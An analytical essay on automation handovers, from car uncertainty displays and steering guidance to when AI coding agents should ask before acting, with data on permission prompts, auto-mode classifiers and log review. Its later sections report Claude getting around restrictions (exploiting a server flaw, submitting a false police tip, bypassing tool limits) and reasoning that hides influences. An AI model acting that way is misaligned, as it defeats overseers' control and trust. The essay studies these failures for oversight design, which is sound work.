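The drivers in Helldin's study may have used the display as permission to look away from the road, which worked because the display was accurate. If people watch the road less whenever the display's bar is full, the display improves safety in failures that the car detects and reduces it in failures that the car misses. The average effect depends on which kind of failure is more common. A simulator study cannot show that, because the researchers decide how often each kind occurs.

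In the largest of these experiments, an uncertainty display by itself made little difference. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, had 215 people watch short documentaries on a simulated windscreen display during a 14-minute automated drive, when they were supposed to stay ready to take over. One group saw only the video. A second also saw coloured bars beside it that grew with the car's uncertainty. For a third, a message telling them to check the environment replaced the video whenever uncertainty was high. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

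| Group | Average time looking at the video area | The same, leaving out periods of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

People spent slightly more time looking at the video with the bars, but the increase could be due to chance. Interruptions reduced viewing time by 20%, and by 25% when combined with the bars. Much of this reduction came while the video was playing normally. After an interruption, people kept glancing back at the road for some time. The interruptions had no measurable effect on how usable people found the system or how much they remembered of the documentaries.

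Looking at the road more did not clearly make people notice more, however. Participants had to press a button when they saw certain roadside signs, and the four groups did about equally well. Nor did anyone have to take over. Other experiments partly fill that gap, but they point in different directions:

- Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, describe a study by Köhn and colleagues that interrupted the driver's other task every 30 seconds and showed the road ahead on the same screen. Drivers reacted faster and felt more aware of the situation, but had a higher mental load.
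- In three of the six failures with a request, Gaspar and colleagues blanked the tablet 0.3 seconds before the request. Drivers looked up sooner but took longer to take over, so a fast glance doesn't guarantee a fast response.

A peripheral display might require less attention than a bar or number. Colley and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues used a strip of lights to show the car's manoeuvres and nearby hazards as well as takeover requests. Drivers handled takeovers better with it than with lights that showed only the requests, and their gaze behaviour also improved. However, the strip did not show how close the car was to its limit.

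Designers could also show the information only when the system requests a takeover. Colley and colleagues tested this online with 225 people, using a simulated takeover at roadworks. They compared eight designs that varied in how much detail they gave and whether they used sound. People rated the informative designs higher than no information, but abstract information did not improve how much they knew about the situation. By the time of the request, it may be too late for a display to replace looking at the road.

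### Steering guidance that suddenly stops

Drivers can feel a force on the steering wheel without taking their eyes off the road. De Winter and Dodou objected to continuous guidance, and a later simulator experiment with 32 people tested their objection by comparing continuous guidance with guidance that acts only past a boundary.

Each participant drove the same winding road at 100 km/h with five kinds of steering. The first had no guidance. Two kinds pushed the car back only when it was about to drift more than half a metre from the lane's centre, and one of these kept pushing until the car was nearly central again. The other two guided the driver continuously, one with normal force and one with twice that force. Near the end of each guided drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a bend.

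| Guidance | Furthest from the centre in an earlier, matching bend | Furthest from the centre after guidance stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 cm | 46 cm |
| Past the boundary only | 42 cm | 46 cm |
| Past the boundary, then back to the centre | 37 cm | 48 cm |
| Continuous | 34 cm | 56 cm |
| Continuous, double force | 27 cm | 68 cm |

People with stronger help steered better while they had it but worse just after losing it. On average, drivers with double force went from the best position to the worst. They were the only group that did significantly worse on this measure than people who had steered without help throughout.

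The after-effect was not very dangerous. Drivers soon adapted, and even with double force they were on average never less than 3.7 seconds from crossing the edge of the lane in that bend. Over the much longer drive before the shutdown, drivers with no guidance or with boundary guidance came as close as about 2.5 seconds. Both types of guidance prevented large errors equally well before the shutdown, but drivers found normal continuous guidance more satisfying than guidance that switched on and off at the boundary.

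Driving gets modestly worse when continuous guidance stops, and the effect grows with the force of the guidance. Part of the effect may depend on how people use the guidance. With double force, some drivers resisted the wheel and others almost let go. The road had no traffic and each drive took about seven minutes, so the experiment cannot show what happens to someone who has relied on the guidance for a year. It also provides little evidence about Level 3 handbacks, because these drivers were holding the wheel and watching the road when the guidance stopped.

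### Whether continuous information can replace an alarm

The heartbeat, the seven bars and the Iowa displays all came with a takeover request. Adding a continuous display to the alarm usually prepared people better and sometimes led to a faster takeover, but no experiment here shows that continuous information can replace an alarm for a person who is doing something else.

Seppelt and Lee come closest to testing whether continuous information could replace warnings. They compared the two and found that continuous information worked better. But their drivers were steering, so they had to watch the road anyway. For people who are already supervising the system, a continuous indication of its limits may well be more useful than a warning when it reaches them.

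In the icing experiment, professional pilots had no alarm, only a moving column to alert them, and 40% noticed the problem as the aircraft began to stall. An alarm on the column's position would probably have alerted them sooner. If the column moved forward at a steady rate, an alarm set at half its travel would have sounded after 46 seconds, while the quickest pilot on autopilot noticed the problem after 52. Such an alarm would also have sounded in some harmless situations, so its threshold would have to balance earlier warnings against false alarms, but pilots could then use the column to judge how serious the alert was.

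The type of failure determines which information is worth adding. When the automation is compensating for a slowly growing disturbance, moving controls can help a pilot whose hands are on them. When a car can detect that its sensors are becoming unreliable, as in fog, a confidence display can prepare the driver, preferably with a sound when it changes so the driver doesn't have to keep checking it. When a hazard appears within a second or two, a gradual display is too slow to help. If the car doesn't detect the failure at all, neither a display nor an alarm will help.

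Researchers could test whether a continuous display can replace an alarm by comparing four groups of drivers: those with an alarm 6 seconds before the system reaches its limit, those with an alarm 26 seconds before, those with a silent display that starts to fall at 26 seconds, and those with both the display and the 6-second alarm. Comparing the display with the 26-second alarm would separate the benefit of continuous information from the benefit of extra time. The display should sometimes fall and recover, and both alarms should sometimes prove unnecessary. Most importantly, drivers should use the car for weeks with few failures, because people who watch a gauge closely during a 40-minute experiment may stop looking at it before they need it in longer use.

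## When AI agents should stop and ask

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. Like an autopilot, it sometimes has to hand its task back to a person, but the handover is usually not urgent. An agent fixing a bug can stop and wait while the programmer is at lunch, because the delay does no harm to the code. The exceptions are tasks in which waiting causes harm, such as a half-finished database update that is locking out customers.

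An agent's limits are harder to locate than a car's, because a carmaker can mark a tunnel on a map but nobody has a list of the bugs an agent cannot fix or the web pages it will misread. However, an agent can often tell in advance that it cannot undo an action, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, and it should ask any questions before taking that action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four that it cannot undo.

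A programmer who comes back from lunch has to work out what the agent has done before judging its next step. Approving the step takes a second, but understanding 40 minutes of the agent's changes may take ten minutes. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same problem, but their plant kept running while they caught up.

### A rule for asking

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published the basic rule for deciding when to ask in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and started setting up the appointment if it was high. Horvitz set the cut-offs by comparing the expected value of each option, taking into account the annoyance of a needless question.

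An agent can decide whether to ask before acting by weighing four quantities: the chance *p* that the action is a mistake, the chance *q* that the person will catch the mistake if asked, the loss *L* if nobody catches it, and the burden *c* of asking.

expected loss without asking = p × L

expected loss with asking = p × (1 − q) × L + c

Asking is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

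p × q × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to make a change to a customer database, and the change has a 2% chance of being wrong. A wrong change would cost $500, and asking a programmer to check it would take $5 of the programmer's time. If the programmer catches 80% of mistakes, asking prevents an average loss of $8 and is worth the $5. If the programmer catches only 20%, asking prevents an average loss of $2, and the agent should go ahead without asking. Asking breaks even when the programmer catches 50% of mistakes.

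*q* mattered less for LookOut because users know whether they want a meeting. It also matters less when a coding agent asks what its user meant. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread a request, which would waste $50 of work. If asking costs $1 and the user can settle the matter 95% of the time, the question prevents an average loss of $9.50. Clarifying questions can therefore be worth asking even when little is at stake, especially before the work starts, when the user has no earlier steps to reconstruct.

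The formula leaves out the harm done when a person refuses a sound action. If the programmer refuses 3% of sound changes and each refusal wastes $20, asking costs another 59 cents on average. That hardly matters here, but it would for an agent whose actions are almost always right.

Designers can also reduce the loss from a mistake instead of having the agent ask first. If a backup cuts the cost of a wrong database change from $500 to $20, the expected loss falls to 40 cents, so a $5 question is not worth asking even if the reviewer catches every mistake. A sandbox also reduces the loss, by isolating the agent's tools from anything they could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

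### How more questions can catch fewer mistakes

The share of mistakes the programmer catches depends partly on how often the agent asks. In a hypothetical session, an agent takes 100 actions. Ten are risky, each with a 2% chance of a mistake. The other 90 are routine, each with a 0.1% chance. Any mistake costs $500. If the agent asks only about the risky actions, the programmer spends $5 of time on each and catches 80% of the mistakes. If it asks about all 100, the programmer hurries, spends $1 of time on each and catches 20%.

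| | Asks about 10 actions | Asks about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes caught | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| Loss prevented | $80 | $29 |
| Cost of asking | $50 | $100 |
| Net result | +$30 | −$71 |

Asking about everything costs twice as much and catches about a third as many mistakes. If one extra prompt lowers the catch rate on the ten risky actions by one percentage point, it adds $1 of expected loss, and the agent should add that to the cost of the time a needless question takes.

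Field data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that this happens. For a long time, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

If 2% of actions are mistakes, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading. The higher rejection rate for plans does not prove that people read plans more carefully either, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. To measure attention, someone has to plant a mistake and see who catches it.

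Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

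With the database figures, a question prevents $1.70 of loss at the first of these rates and 50 cents at the second. A $5 question is worth asking only if the expected loss without it is at least $29 early in the session and $100 later on. A reflexive click costs perhaps three cents for two seconds of the operator's time, so even a barely read prompt can in theory be worth showing, but only if nothing else would catch the mistake more reliably.

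The catch rate may well be higher on real projects, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The fall over the session could partly reflect that people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher to reach the 50% needed in the database example.

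### Four ways to decide

The simplest agents follow a permission list, a fixed list of actions that need approval. The list is predictable and easy to inspect, but it covers types of action, and the same command can be routine or disastrous depending on how it is used. For example, an agent that can upload code to its team's private repository without asking might also leak that code by uploading it to a public one.

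People also loosen lists of actions that require approval when the prompts interrupt them too often. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

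**Confidence.** An agent can ask when it is unsure, provided that its confidence matches how often it succeeds. Suppose it reports being 98% sure, but its actions at that level of confidence fail 10% of the time. The true value of *p* is then five times what the agent believes. Asking the programmer who catches 20% of mistakes would prevent $10 of loss, but the agent would estimate $2 and skip a question it should have asked.

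Ren and colleagues, in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), dealt with this by calibrating a language model that planned a robot's actions. Their method, based on a statistical technique called conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The model lists several possible next actions and gives each one a score.
2. Examples with known right answers determine a cut-off for the scores.
3. The robot discards every option below the cut-off.
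4. If one option is left, the robot acts. If several are left, it asks.

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a metal and a plastic bowl on the counter, might keep both options and ask which one to use. The designer can choose how often the right action must be among the options the robot keeps, say 90% of the time, and the method guarantees that rate on average. The guarantee holds only for tasks that resemble the calibration examples, which is hard to ensure for an agent that may visit any website. The method also treats all mistakes alike, however serious they are.

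**Learning to defer.** A low-confidence agent gains nothing by asking somebody who would do worse. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a model to account for the person's accuracy. For example, an agent might be right 60% of the time on one kind of case, where people are right 55% of the time, and 90% of the time on another, where people are right 95% of the time. An agent that goes by its own confidence hands over the first kind, but one that has learned to defer hands over the second. This brings something like *q* into the decision. The method's weakness is its training data, which record how well people did when they were asked questions at a particular rate. If the agent asks ten times as often, those records no longer describe the people answering.

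Since August 2026, Claude Code's default for most individual and team plans has been "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic tested this second model on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment, and it blocked 937 (89%).

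The classifier blocked 800 commands that a human tester had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier let through. If either one could veto a command, the pair would have stopped 943, a rate just 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's alone. If the classifier had instead referred the commands it flagged to the same testers for a final decision, the pair would have stopped only 137. As in Sorkin and Woods's analysis of an alarm with a human monitor, adding a person can make the combination worse.

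Every command in this comparison was dangerous, so the 89% does not measure how often the classifier interferes with harmless work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier sometimes does this, and may also allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little information about the environment. The classifier initially missed 12% of attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after improvements.

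Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker because users mostly chose the mode themselves and may choose manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the rule, since such changes could cause enormous losses and are rare enough for a reviewer to stay alert.

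In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Three in a row is a reasonable sign that the agent is stuck. The session limit is a cruder sign, because an agent working through the night could reach it with one block every half hour. Either way, the user is asked to approve individual commands just when the work has gone wrong, without having followed it. An account of what the agent had tried and why each attempt was blocked would probably help the user more than seeing only the next command.

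### Needless questions and missing ones

An agent that asks about everything will never miss a necessary question, so a fair test must also count needless ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built such a test from real software problems in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They removed details from the problem descriptions and let the agent ask a simulated user who knew the missing details. For comparison, they also used the complete descriptions, which required no questions. The models they tested had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, and tended not to ask at all unless encouraged to. When they did ask about an incomplete description, they solved considerably more problems.

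Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to how often current agents ask. A more lasting limitation is that the test's simulated user answers the fiftieth question as well as the first, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment had largely stopped paying attention by that point.

Data from ordinary use cover real people but cannot show which questions were missing. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is what one would hope to see, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments. Its most common reasons for stopping were these:

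| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last row is a request to check the agent's work. In most of the others, the agent asks for something the person knows or can find out, so it is likely to get a useful answer. The most common reason people gave for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, and the agent could have asked for some of that context. Claude sorted these reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

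People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In the same data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, and argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

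The Decoder, a technology news site, described the same figures less generously, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without interruption. Some of the increase may also be substitution, because users who have switched off the prompts have to interrupt a bad action instead of refusing it. The figures don't measure whether people interrupted when it mattered.

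### Working around a restriction

An agent that runs into a restriction has good reason to stop, since somebody probably put the restriction there on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude carried on anyway. It ran commands through a flaw in a server's software, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning the agent could not finish its task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

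The rule for asking would have favoured a question in most such cases. If there is a 50% chance that a website's owner would object, the harm in that case would be $100, and the person in charge would spot the problem 80% of the time, asking prevents $40 of loss on average. But the rule works only if the agent counts the owner's loss as well as its own unfinished task. Training can teach it to ignore the owner's loss if tasks reward only completion, because the agent then gets full marks for working around a restriction and nothing for stopping. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training tasks that reward working around tool restrictions. The company has also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

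In at least one case, an agent failed for a different reason, because it misjudged which step was irreversible. It had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it pressed the button several times because it expected another confirmation page. More willingness to ask would not have helped, but a tool that held every submission until somebody approved it would have.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models is stricter. Its central provision is that a model should fail a task if finishing it would mean breaking a rule in the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that models must stay within their authorised scope and respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down.

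This replaces the expected-value calculation with a fixed limit, so an agent that badly underestimates the harm of a shortcut still has to stop. But it also has to stop when the shortcut is harmless. Much of that disadvantage disappears if the agent reports which restriction it met and lets somebody with the authority to lift it decide. The user cannot lift every restriction, however, because the draft sets some requirements that neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override.

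Stopping partway through a task can also create problems. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario that checks whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without undoing the finished steps on its own initiative. Leaving those steps in place seems right, because undoing them is a new action with its own risks, and the person may want to keep the files already transferred.

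The code is not evidence of how Microsoft's models behave, because the company has not yet trained any model on it. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and accepts that models may act differently in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. An agent is least likely to recognise that a rule applies in those situations.

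### Whether people read the log

Most coding agents show a running list of their actions, often with a written account of their reasoning. This looks like the continuous information that Norman wanted from an autopilot, given in plain words. A user who sees "the tests still fail, trying a third approach" gets the kind of update that Norman's talkative first officer would have given the captain.

The amount of text is one obstacle to reviewing an agent's log. In January 2026 the typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. If an agent acts every five seconds, a 45-minute turn produces 540 log entries. Reading each for three seconds would take 27 minutes, more than half the length of the turn, and few people would spend that long reading about a task they had delegated.

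A list of actions is also more like the 747's turned control wheel than a gauge, because the reader has to put the signs of trouble together. A short status line could make them clearer by showing, for example, that the agent has tried four fixes, that failing tests have risen from 3 to 11, and that it is now editing files the user never mentioned. These are rough equivalents of an autopilot's effort and trend.

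Direct evidence that people read these logs is scarce. Some users in Anthropic's data interrupted the agent to supply missing information, which shows that they were following the work. But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often notice without reading the log. In the permission experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command that was in front of them and waiting for an answer, so it is hard to believe that they would have spotted it scrolling past in a log. More hopefully, people rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they will engage with a short text when it arrives before the work and requires a decision.

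Written reasoning can mislead even a careful reader. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. These models are old and the tasks were artificial, but an explanation that omits a real influence on the answer misleads in the same way as a confidence display that stays full while the car drifts.

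Other programs may become the main readers of an agent's log. Microsoft's draft forbids its models to reason or communicate in ways people cannot plainly understand. According to InfoCom, the purpose is to let researchers or automated systems monitor them. A program can read all 540 entries and interrupt the user about only one, but someone has to choose the threshold for interrupting. If no program reads the log, it is mainly useful for finding out afterwards what happened. One of the forms Claude submitted was a false tip to the Philadelphia police, sent on 18 July 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to the police department, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later.
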